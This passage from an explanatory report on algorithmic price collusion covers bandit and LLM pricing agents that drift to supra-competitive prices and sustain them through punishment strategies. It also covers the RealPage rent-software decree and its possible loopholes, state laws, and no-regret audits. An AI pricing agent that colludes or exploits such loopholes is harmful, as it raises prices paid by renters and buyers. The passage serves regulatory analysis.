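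Many online sellers may already ignore their rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of Amazon's best-selling products used pricing algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

### Experimenting as if alone

A seller that can't see its competitors can still learn from its own profits. The usual tool is a bandit algorithm, which picks among options using only its own past rewards for each. (The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them wants to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the rest.) A widely used version, the upper-confidence-bound or UCB rule, gives each price *p* a score:

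$$\text{score}(p) = \bar{\pi}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(p)}}$$

The first term is the average profit the seller has earned at that price. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when *n*(*p*), the number of times the seller has tried the price by period *t*, is small. The seller always charges the price with the highest score, so only tie-breaking is random. A monopolist facing stable demand is certain to find its best price this way, and in the long run no other algorithm loses less profit while searching.

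If two sellers use the rule in Banchio and Mantegazza's two-price game, each tries both prices once in the first two periods. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. The high price therefore looks worthless to both sellers if they happen to choose opposite prices in both periods.

| Period | High price: average profit (times tried) | Score | Low price: average profit (times tried) | Score | Both charge |
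|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (1) | 1.48 | 1.25 (1) | 2.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 (1) | 1.67 | 0.94 (2) | 2.11 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 (1) | 1.79 | 0.83 (3) | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 (1) | 1.89 | 0.78 (4) | 1.73 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.50 (2) | 1.89 | 0.78 (4) | 1.77 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.67 (3) | 1.84 | 0.78 (4) | 1.80 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.75 (4) | 1.80 | 0.78 (4) | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.75 (4) | 1.82 | 0.75 (5) | 1.71 | 2 |

The bonus for the neglected high price grows until both sellers try it again in period 6. Because they try it together, each earns 1, and their estimate of that price's payoff rises. By period 10,000, they have charged the low price only about 1 percent of the time.

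Hansen and colleagues prove that this always happens in two-price markets of this type if demand has no randomness. After two periods, both sellers hold the same four numbers, whether their prices matched or were opposite. Both apply the same rule to those numbers, so they set identical prices from period 3 onward and never again observe what they would earn by undercutting.

### How much noise it takes to keep prices low

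Real demand fluctuates, which gives the two sellers different records and so different scores. To see how much this matters, Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers with no costs, 91 available prices from 0.10 to 1.00, and sales of

$$q_i = 0.48 - 0.9\,p_i + 0.6\,p_j.$$

The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 while its rival's price stays the same loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival also raises its price by 0.10 in the same period, the seller loses only 0.03. A seller that ignores its rival concludes from the smaller loss that its customers are only a third as sensitive to price as they really are.

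In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues analyze two sellers that each fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales. If the two sellers' past prices moved in perfect step, each chooses 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. If their past prices were unrelated, each estimates its customers' sensitivity correctly, and both end up at 0.48/(2 × 0.9 − 0.6) = 0.40. Hansen and colleagues call this reasoning "almost correct" because it takes the correlation as given, although the algorithms themselves produce it.

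The simulations ran a tuned version of the UCB rule 500 times at each noise level, with each run lasting two million periods. The noise column shows the most that chance could add to or take from one period's profit.

| Noise | Median price | Collusion index by prices | Median gap between the two sellers' prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
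| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |

Prices jump when the noise falls from 2.5 to 1. A noise level of 1 is still high, about seven times the competitive profit of 0.144 per period, though much of the noise averages out over two million periods. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise would break the pattern in general. A regulator therefore can't assume that ordinary fluctuations in sales will keep such sellers' prices competitive.

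The sellers do not keep these prices high through threats. At the lowest noise level, each seller earned only 81 percent of what it could have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. Having each seller independently charge a random price 1 percent of the time, and otherwise the price with the best average profit, was enough to prevent the problem. The median price was then 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

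Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in Amazon prices for 830 products. The prices of each product's top two sellers tended to be either nearly uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. The two sellers' prices were more correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, for products whose demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not see the sellers' algorithms or costs, and shared changes in cost would also make prices move together.

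### When bandits compete and when they cooperate

Douglas and colleagues extend the analysis to other bandit algorithms. What matters in their account is synchronicity, meaning how often the rival made the same choice as the seller. Let *s*_H be the share of a seller's high-price periods in which its rival also charged the high price, and *s*_L the same share for the low price. In the two-price game, the high price has earned the seller *s*_H on average and the low price 1.25 − 0.625*s*_L, so the high price looks better if

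$$s_H + 0.625\,s_L > 1.25.$$

If the two shares are equal, each must exceed about 77 percent. If the sellers choose independently, the left side can't exceed 1, so the high price never looks better. Douglas and colleagues prove the same for every game with this structure. Whether the sellers end up synchronized depends on how they explore.

| Bandits | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Random choices at a constant rate | Always competitive |
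| Random choices for a fixed period, then the better price forever | Sometimes collusive, less often after a longer trial |
| Random choices that gradually fade out | Either, depending on the profits |
| Identical UCB rules, no noise | Always collusive |
| UCB rules with different exploration bonuses | Collusive in 41.3 percent of 73,000 runs |
| Identical UCB rules that start at different times | Collusive in 37.7 percent of 71,000 runs |

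A fixed trial period is fairly safe if it is long. Douglas and colleagues derive an approximation in which every additional five periods of trials roughly halve the chance of collusion in the two-price game. Fading exploration is harder to judge. It tends to produce collusion when both sellers earn less than about a quarter as much at the low price as at the high one, because both learn from early competition that the low price earns little. Exploring for longer can make collusion more likely in that case.

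The first row of the table seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents kept returning to high prices while exploring at a constant rate. Two differences probably explain this. Those Q-learning agents gave recent profits more weight, while these bandits average over everything they have seen. Douglas and colleagues also count only a permanent preference for the high price as collusion, so a pair that cycled between high and low prices would not count.

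Making sellers experiment with random prices forever, as a regulator might propose, would cost them money. Under standard bandit theory, sellers should therefore let exploration fade, which gives firms an ordinary business reason to use the algorithms that sometimes collude. Firms that buy these algorithms from the same vendor are more likely to make synchronized choices, even if the vendor has done nothing to encourage high prices.

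### Estimating demand without the rival

Sellers often estimate a demand curve instead of keeping a separate average for each price. A 2015 study by Cooper and co-authors, summarized in the appendix by Hansen and colleagues, examines two sellers that do this while ignoring each other. If the sellers know how sensitive their customers are to price and have to learn only the overall level of demand, they reach the competitive price. If they know the level but not the sensitivity, they reach the monopoly price. If they know neither, they can settle above or below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

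Unlike Cooper's sellers, those in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) experiment deliberately. Each seller starts by setting independent random prices, then repeatedly estimates demand and charges the price that looks best. Prices still rise above the competitive level, because the later rounds of estimating and repricing make the sellers' prices move together.

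*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that keep experimenting with their prices. They face linear demand with random shocks, and each seller's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices combined. An "oblivious" seller fits a line to its own past prices and sales, calculates the best price from that line, and adds a small random change that is independent of the other sellers' changes.

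If these changes shrink over time, but not so fast that random shocks distort the estimates, Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices settle down. The theorem doesn't say where. In one of their examples with two identical sellers, both charge

$$p = \frac{2.5}{2 - 0.4\,(1+r)},$$

if they settle on the same price, where *r* measures how closely their past prices moved together. If past prices were unrelated, *r* is 0 and the price is 1.56, the competitive level. If they moved in perfect step, *r* is 1 and the price is 2.08, the monopoly level, which is a third higher. An *r* of 0.5 gives 1.79. Prices that moved in opposite directions lead to a price below the competitive one. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most pairs ended above the competitive price.

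When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level instead. The seller that experiments more learns its own demand correctly, while the other keeps misreading its rival's experiments as changes in its own demand. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore want to experiment at least as much as its rival, until no seller lets its experiments fade.

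Prices then provably converge to the competitive level, provided the experiments are large enough relative to the sellers' effect on each other. Prices also converged in simulated markets that violated this condition by a factor of 10 to 100, so the result seems to hold much more widely than the proof covers.

The table shows average revenue per period in another of their examples, where the competitive revenue is 3.19 and the monopoly revenue is 3.91. An informed seller includes its rival's price in its demand estimate.

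| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Revenue of seller 1 | Revenue of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, small experiments | Oblivious, small experiments | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Oblivious, large experiments | Oblivious, large experiments | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Oblivious | Informed | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Informed | Informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Oblivious | Informed, knows seller 1's next price | 3.14 | 3.41 |

Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does better by looking at its rivals' prices, and that ignoring them is not a reliable way to collude. This conclusion depends on sellers that ignore rivals' prices continuing to experiment. If two such sellers reduce their experimentation at the same rate, they could earn more than the competitive revenue. Wu and Zeevi consider matching rates unlikely without coordination, but firms that buy the same program with the same default settings would have matching rates automatically.

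### When only one seller can see

The last row of the table shows that hiding prices from only one seller can raise what both sellers charge. When the oblivious seller experiments with its price, the informed seller immediately moves its own price part of the way in the same direction. The oblivious seller therefore underestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more. By Wu and Zeevi's formulas, the oblivious seller ends up charging about 1.98 and the informed one 1.84, compared with a competitive price of 1.79. If the informed seller doesn't know its rival's next price in advance, prices remain at the competitive level.

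Partial blindness also affects sellers that rely on punishment. Keppo and colleagues model a seller that notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ and then charges the competitive price forever. Using the same notation as for the trigger strategy, a high price is sustainable if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_d-\pi_c}{(\pi_d-\pi_c)+\rho\,(\pi_c-\pi_n)}.$$

In the standard test market, sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of at least 0.39 if sellers notice every price cut, 0.56 if they notice half and 0.87 if they notice one in ten. Agents with the usual discount factor of 0.95 would need to notice only about 3.4 percent of cuts, so noise would have to hide nearly every cut to protect buyers from such patient agents.

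The model leaves out false alarms, in which a seller mistakes weak demand for a rival's price cut and starts a price war. False alarms should make collusion less profitable, but Conjeaud and colleagues list a 2021 study by Calvano's group on imperfect monitoring among the results suggesting that algorithmic collusion is robust.

A seller's own sales can also reveal what its rival did. When both sellers in the standard market charge 1.775 and one cuts its price to 1.60, the other's sales fall by about 30 percent. If demand is steady, an agent has little need to see its rival's price to detect that something changed.

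Keppo and colleagues ran two of their patient DeepSeek agents in the standard market and let only one see its rival's past prices. Over ten runs, the average price was about 1.58, or 7 percent above the competitive price, compared with 22 percent when both agents could see each other's past prices.

In the run described in detail, the blind agent settled on a price of 1.60 early and stayed there. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut, settling at 1.55. By the demand formula, it earned about 0.277 per period and the blind agent 0.248. Both profits were above the competitive level of 0.223 but below the 0.327 each would earn if both charged 1.80. The agent with more information therefore earned less than it would have against an equally informed rival.

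Keppo and colleagues never made both agents blind, so their experiment provides little evidence about a ban that applied to everyone. Even without seeing anything its rival did, the blind agent chose a price well above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, hiding prices from one agent lowered the average price only from 2.31 to about 2.08, still above the monopoly price.

### What hiding prices costs

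When conditions are stable, an honest seller that cannot see rivals' prices earns moderately less. In the DeepSeek run, the blind agent would have earned about 3 percent more by charging its best price against a rival charging 1.55. In Wu and Zeevi's example, the oblivious sellers earned 1 to 6 percent less than informed ones, mainly because they had to keep experimenting.

Not seeing rivals' prices is a bigger handicap when the market changes. Suppose a seller using the UCB rule has charged one price 10,000 times when its rival's costs fall and the rival permanently lowers its own price. The seller would have to charge its old price another 10,000 times before its average profit at that price moved even halfway to the new level. If it could see the rival's price, it could detect the cut immediately. Newer bandit algorithms can discard outdated data, but one that can't see rivals' prices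 still has to detect the change from its own sales.

Hiding prices could hurt buyers more than sellers. A shop can't easily show a price to customers while hiding it from a competitor's software, which can read the same website. A rule that hid prices from everyone would make it harder for buyers to find the cheaper seller. In Germany, a public database that lets drivers compare petrol prices made the market more competitive, according to research that Conjeaud and colleagues cite. A similar scheme in Western Australia appears to have raised prices, but it also makes all stations change their prices at the same time once a day.

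If buyers in the standard market found prices harder to compare, they would respond less to price differences. By a rough calculation, with μ at 0.35, the competitive price itself would be about 1.61, the level that agents reached earlier by overestimating μ. That is higher than the average price Keppo and colleagues measured with one blind agent.

A narrower rule could leave posted prices public but forbid pricing software from using them. An authority would then have to inspect each program's inputs. A rule could also let software see only averages of rivals' past prices. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, these averages supported collusion less readily than current prices did. Limits on competitors' private data, such as those in the RealPage settlement, avoid the harm to buyers because buyers never saw that data.

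## The RealPage decree on competitors' data

A US court has approved a limit on which competitors' records RealPage's rent-pricing software may use. RealPage is the largest provider of commercial software for pricing apartments in the United States. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024. In November 2025 the department and RealPage agreed on a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial. It specifies what data the software may use, how RealPage may train it and how some of its features must work.

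### How the software set rents

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the case and the settlement, describes three RealPage programs. Two, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage took these records from the landlords' property management software. The third, Lease Rent Options, used data that landlords entered by hand.

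AI Revenue Management works from predictions, whereas the agents in simulated markets find prices by trial and error. One model estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. Two others estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord has approved a renewal offer and one after. The program combines these estimates with other data to recommend a rent, which the landlord can reject.

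The department alleged that landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share private data through RealPage and the other to use a program that aligned their prices. These landlords had all signed contracts with RealPage, whereas sellers that only watch each other's prices have made no agreement. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

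### What the program may use to recommend a rent

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) separates two uses of data. "Model training" means fitting the program's models, and "runtime operation" means later running the program to recommend a rent. At runtime, RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings, with a few exceptions. Nonpublic data includes the rents tenants actually pay, lease end dates, occupancy and the number of applications. Asking rents and advertised discounts are public.

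Suppose two buildings advertise apartments at $2,000 a month, and one landlord privately gives a tenant a free month on a one-year lease, so the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. Before the decree, RealPage's software could use that lease when it next recommended a rent for the other building. A landlord who expects rivals' software to react so quickly has less to gain from a discount. Under the decree, the software can use only the advertised $2,000 when it recommends the rival's rent.

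The decree hides privately negotiated rents from the program but leaves visible discounts that a landlord advertises or quotes to anyone who reasonably appears to be looking for an apartment. The program can therefore still respond when a competitor openly cuts its price. In the simulated markets, agents needed only posted prices to punish a cut.

Landlords can also enter competitors' private data themselves. If a landlord enters a competitor's rents, the program may use them to recommend rents to that landlord, but RealPage must not pass them on to other landlords. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favors strong antitrust enforcement, warns that in a town with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' lease forecasts and enter them. Exchanging such information may be illegal, but the authorities would have to discover it.

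The text of the judgment forbids RealPage to train its models on data entered this way, although the institute believes that it may. But the institute's main point is correct. The department says that recommendations will use only a landlord's own private data and public data, and the exception for data that landlords enter makes that untrue.

Two smaller exceptions keep the software usable. If a building has less than two years of records and its landlord has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from another owner's building. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for competing buildings in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of landlord surveys it conducted before September 30, 2024.

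The institute also finds a possible loophole in the definitions. The scope of the ban on other owners' data depends on which buildings count as the "subject property". If the term means only the building whose rent the program is currently setting, the program can't use any other landlord's private data. If it means all the buildings that RealPage prices, the ban might cover only landlords who don't use its pricing software, and customers could keep pooling their data. The institute thinks the first reading is better but expects RealPage to favor whichever reading suits it.

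That reading would be hard to defend in court, because the department's explanation plainly rules it out and the judgment directs the court to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, even where the wording is ambiguous.

### Training on old leases

A runtime ban alone would be easy to evade. RealPage could retrain its models every night on competitors' latest leases, and the next day's recommendations would then reflect much of the same information. The decree therefore requires that other owners' private data used for training be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases. Since some leases run longer than a year, the department also set a simpler test that treats data at least 16 months old as free of active leases.

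The decree further limits the use of private rents. RealPage may use them to train only the model that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer, because that model needs the offered rent as an input. It may not use them to calculate an average market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

The remaining training limit is geographic. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on other owners' private data may not distinguish between places at all. The department reasons that most states are larger than the metropolitan areas in which landlords compete. One exception is the District of Columbia, which the judgment counts as a state although it is only part of the Washington metropolitan area.

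These limits make it hard to use training data to track what a competitor is charging now, but they allow all of RealPage's customers to rely on the same conclusions about tenants, drawn from old data. Suppose most landlords in a city raised rents together two years ago. Few tenants would have moved, because the alternatives had also become more expensive. A model trained on that period could underestimate how many tenants would leave if one landlord raised its rent alone, and making the data a year older would not correct the error. Hansen, Misra and Pai found the same error in sellers that ignored each other but whose prices moved together.

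Old, coarse data should also make the program worse at its legitimate job. The American Antitrust Institute cites work by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim in which wide use of pricing software went along with faster rent cuts when demand was expected to be weak. A model trained without recent local leases might adjust rents more slowly. But RealPage can fill much of the gap with public sources, such as census figures on vacancies and the property site Zillow's monthly rent data. The institute suspects that this is why RealPage accepted the limits. If so, the decree makes the software only slightly less accurate for landlords, and it may also do less to stop the software from raising rents.

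### Rents that rose more easily than they fell

The complaint also challenged rules in the software that favored higher rents. For each type of apartment, the program calculated a market range from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below that range, but it could recommend one above it.

Suppose the range is $1,500 to $2,000 and the program may exceed the top by 5 percent. Under the old design, it could recommend rents from $1,500 to $2,100. RealPage must now let landlords also allow recommendations up to 5 percent below the range, which lowers the minimum to $1,425. The range can no longer depend on competitors' current private data, but it can still depend on their asking rents.

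The landlord must choose the limits on daily changes, and they must be the same in both directions. Unequal limits could let a program push rents up even if demand was not rising. For example, if the program could raise its recommendation by 3 percent a day but lower it by only 1 percent, ten days of maximum increases and ten of maximum decreases would leave the recommendation more than 20 percent higher.

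Several other terms remove similar biases:

- RealPage may not reduce the number of apartments the program aims to lease, since a lower target leads to a higher recommended rent.
- When a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, the program may raise the rent using only that building's own information.
- A landlord who wants recommendations accepted automatically must set the conditions for this individually.
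- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder for them to reject one.

These terms stop a supplier from building the same upward bias into every customer's pricing. But landlords, who profit from high rents, still make the final choice and can choose a minimum that keeps their rents up.

### One program for many landlords

The decree still allows competing landlords to use the same program. The American Antitrust Institute objects that RealPage could therefore go on coordinating their rents, even without private data. In its example, RealPage advises every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20 percent. Each landlord expects that competitors have received similar advice, so it can safely raise its own rents by 10 percent.

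In this example nobody accepts the recommendation, so the terms that make recommendations easier to reject don't help. The institute therefore argues that the gap between recommended and final rents is a better measure of the software's influence than the acceptance rate.

The standard test market roughly illustrates why landlords might follow the pricing advice voluntarily. If both sellers raise their prices 10 percent above the competitive level, each earns about 25 percent more profit. A seller that then chose its best price against the other's higher one would gain only about 2.5 percent more. With more sellers, the temptation to undercut would be stronger, and a real landlord could not be sure what the others would do. But landlords may find it easy to resist a small gain from undercutting when they have all heard the same advice.

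The decree restricts shared pricing rules in one case. When a building lacks enough records, RealPage can invent a demand curve for it without using private data, but it may not give the same invented curve to buildings with different owners in one metropolitan area. The department evidently recognized that a shared rule can align prices without shared data, but it did not extend this restriction to the program as a whole.

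The department told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a group that favors tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

### Approval and enforcement

The court approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), dated May 18, calls the approval "final" in its headline but "preliminary" in its summary. Federal antitrust settlements receive one court approval, after a public comment period, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the next day that the judge had approved the deal.

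The Justice Department listed RealPage's agreement among its "proposed settlements" in July, but that is weak evidence that approval was still pending. The same list included the landlord Greystar, whose case had ended in March with the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026). RealPage's settlement binds only the company and the federal government. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's own case was continuing.

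The decree lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. A monitor, chosen by the department and paid by RealPage, checks compliance for three years, which can be extended by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the code, the records of how RealPage trains its models and the way the program sets rents. This is the kind of access Harrington wanted authorities to have. The monitor's task is simpler than recognizing a punishing rule in a neural network, because most of the decree's terms concern which data goes into the program and which settings landlords can change.

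The suit also named six large landlords. By September 2026, all but Camden Property Trust had settled with the department, according to Multifamily Dive. One of the landlord agreements, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, bars the company from using outside software trained on other owners' private data, however old. But it also lets Willow Bridge use any program that complies with the RealPage judgment, which allows such training.

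The Willow Bridge agreement addresses one gap in the RealPage decree by barring Willow Bridge from agreeing with competing landlords or managers, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing program. Landlords could still each choose RealPage independently.

### State laws

Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* lists laws on pricing algorithms that California, New York and Connecticut have passed. The laws differ in whether they restrict private data or the shared use of an algorithm.

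| State | Markets covered | What the law forbids | Software that uses only public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All | Using or distributing a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Covered if it uses competitors' data and there is a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York | Rental housing | Setting rents on the advice of software that collects and processes several landlords' data | Can be covered |
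| Connecticut | Rental housing | Setting rents with software that processes competitors' nonpublic data | Not covered |

Connecticut's law is closest to the RealPage decree, because both restrict the use of private data. New York's law goes further by restricting software that performs a "coordinating function" between landlords, whether or not their data is private. RealPage sued over the New York law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the right to free speech.

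California's law covers more markets but requires more proof of wrongdoing. Two petrol stations that independently bought separate programs would face little risk of liability under it. All three definitions also depend on competitors' data, so none clearly covers the institute's example of a supplier that tells everybody to raise rents by 20 percent. Prosecutors would have to treat that as an ordinary conspiracy.

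### The effect on rents

RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman says in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’* that the company's use of private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, partly because the data includes rents that are typically lower than advertised ones.

This is plausible for a single landlord. If competitors advertise apartments at $2,000 but usually sign leases at $1,900, a program that can use only the advertised rents may recommend too high a rent. But the argument omits the case where those competitors use the same program, which gives each of them less reason to offer the discount.

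The available estimates of harm come from a separate suit by renters. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies. All of them deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether the landlords had broken the law. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that each renter's share will depend partly on estimated overcharges, which vary by market from 2 to 13 percent.

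Those estimates cover rents paid up to November 2025, so they can't show whether the decree works. RealPage had 180 days to make the main changes, which put the deadline in late May 2026 at the earliest. Since the most common lease lasts 12 months, many tenants in December 2026 are still paying rents set before that deadline. New construction or weaker demand could also lower rents, so a fair test would have to separate their effects from the decree's.

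The American Antitrust Institute asked the department to keep tracking rents in the cities named in the complaint and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level. The decree lets the department seek further remedies for five years, but the monitor's listed duties concern data, code and training, and do not include measuring rents.

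## Requiring algorithms with a no-regret guarantee

The RealPage decree restricts what goes into a pricing program. A regulator could instead examine the prices the program sets and calculate how much more the seller could have earned with different ones. This missed profit, called regret, should be very small for a seller that competes hard, but it is noticeably larger for one that holds back from undercutting its rivals.

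### Two ways to measure regret

Let *u*ₜ(*p*) be the profit a seller would have made in round *t* by charging *p*, given what its rivals actually charged in that round, and let *p*ₜ be the price it did charge. Its ordinary regret over *T* rounds compares its profit with that of the best single price:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{p}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(p)-u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Swap regret compares it with the best replacement rule σ, such as "charge 9 whenever you charged 10, and leave your other prices alone":

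$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{\sigma}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\big]$$

Suppose two sellers have no costs and can charge 4, 5, 9 or 10. Each round, one unit of demand goes to the cheaper seller, or is split equally if their prices match. The last four columns show what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price in every round.

| Round | Seller's price | Rival's price | Earned | Always 4 | Always 5 | Always 9 | Always 10 |
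|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 10 |

No single price would have earned more than 18 in total, so the seller's ordinary regret is zero. But if it had replaced each 10 with 9, it would have earned 9 instead of 5 in each of the first two rounds. It could not have earned more than 4 in either of the other two, so its swap regret is 8 over four rounds, or 2 per round. Only swap regret captures the seller's failure to undercut its rival's high price.

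Both measures hold the rival's prices fixed, even if the rival would have responded to a price cut by cutting its own price. When both sellers in the standard test market charge 1.775, each has a regret of about 0.031 per round, which is the extra profit it would have earned from the best price cut. The regret is the same whether fear of punishment or a mistaken estimate kept the seller from cutting. A limit on regret therefore covers both punishment and coupling, unlike most of the other constraints.

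Policy regret, a different measure, does account for rivals' reactions. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, reject it as a standard for pricing software because a seller deterred by a threat from cutting its price could have no policy regret. They propose swap regret instead, which they call calibrated regret.

### How an algorithm keeps its regret low

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret shrinks toward zero whatever the other sellers do. One of the simplest gives each price a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every unit of profit the price would have earned, then picks prices with probabilities proportional to their weights. The randomness is essential because a rival that could predict the next price could make it earn nothing in every round.

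To keep swap regret low as well, a program can run a separate copy of this algorithm for each price. The copy for 10 learns whether some other price would do better in the rounds when the program would charge 10. The program then sets its probabilities so that it follows each copy exactly as often as it charges that copy's price. If every copy has little regret, no replacement rule can gain much.

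The stronger guarantee takes longer to achieve. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives formulas for the most regret such algorithms can have after a given number of rounds. With 15 prices, the formulas imply the following waits before average regret is certain to be below 5 percent of the highest possible profit per round:

| What the seller learns each round | Guarantee | Rounds needed | Time if it reprices hourly |
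|---|---|---|---|
| What every price would have earned | Ordinary regret | 4,300 | 6 months |
| What every price would have earned | Swap regret | 65,000 | 7 years |
| Only what its own price earned | Ordinary regret | 112,000 | 13 years |

These are worst-case figures, and the algorithms should learn much faster in a calm market. But an honest seller that had to rely on the guarantee would wait years before it applied. A seller that could do counterfactual updating would wait much less than one that sees only its own sales.

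### Why prices become competitive if everyone complies

If every seller has almost no swap regret, then over all the rounds when a seller charged a particular price, no other price would have earned it noticeably more. Game theorists call a pattern of prices with this property a correlated equilibrium. The sellers' prices may still move together. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because each is responding to the same demand.

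In the standard test market, demand doesn't change and only the competitive price survives. A seller facing a rival at 1.97, the top of the price list, does best by charging about 1.68, and its best price is lower still if the rival charges less. Any price above 1.68 therefore earns less than 1.68 would, whatever the rival does, and a seller that kept charging one would have swap regret. Once both sellers stay at or below 1.68, the same argument rules out prices above 1.56, then 1.51, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.473. A similar argument starting at cost rules out prices that are too low. (With only 15 prices, the process stops at the nearest ones on the list.)

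The result depends on every seller having low swap regret and on the market having only one competitive outcome. It also concerns the whole history of prices, so it doesn't establish how soon they fall or that they stop moving.

Sellers can have low ordinary regret and still collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe a seller that can tell which buyers put a low value on both products. It charges those buyers 0.30 and matches its rival's collusive price of 0.66 for everybody else. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, but replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the problem remains without private information. In its example, one seller steers a rival that uses a common type of no-regret algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more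 than they could in any correlated equilibrium, yet their ordinary regret shrinks to zero.

### An audit of the seller's own data

Hartline and colleagues would let a firm use any algorithm whose records show low swap regret. Requiring sellers to choose from an approved list would instead discourage better algorithms. For every round, the firm would give the auditor the probability its algorithm assigned to each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The auditor would not need the firm's code or any data from its rivals.

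The auditor has to estimate how much the firm would have sold at other prices. Suppose the program had a 1-in-20 chance of charging 9, did charge it, and sold one unit. The auditor records 20 units for that price in that round, and zero in rounds when the program charged something else. Individual entries are far off, but they are correct on average. This works only if the program charges every price now and then, so if an algorithm would otherwise avoid some prices, the firm may have to make it occasionally choose prices at random.

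Next, the auditor computes swap regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have and keeps the lowest figure. The seller passes if that figure plus a margin for error is at most twice a target. Given enough data, a seller whose true regret is within the target will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least twice the target at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

The audit can require an impractical amount of data. To catch two sellers charging 1.775 in the standard market, the auditor would have to set the pass mark below their regret of 0.031. If each of the 15 prices comes up at least 1 percent of the time and the auditor wants 95 percent confidence, the margin given by the formula stays above 0.031 for about 170 billion rounds. Until then, no seller can pass, however competitive it is. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than 5,000 years.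 With five prices, each charged at least 5 percent of the time, it would need about 20 years.

Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a lot of data and say it suits online markets with very frequent transactions. By these figures, even most of those markets would produce data too slowly. The margin has to cover the worst case, and a sharper statistical method might shrink it considerably. For now, though, the audit is closer to a proof of concept than to something an authority could use.

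The random prices would also reduce profit, by about 3 percent against a competitive rival if a seller charged each of the 15 prices at least 1 percent of the time.

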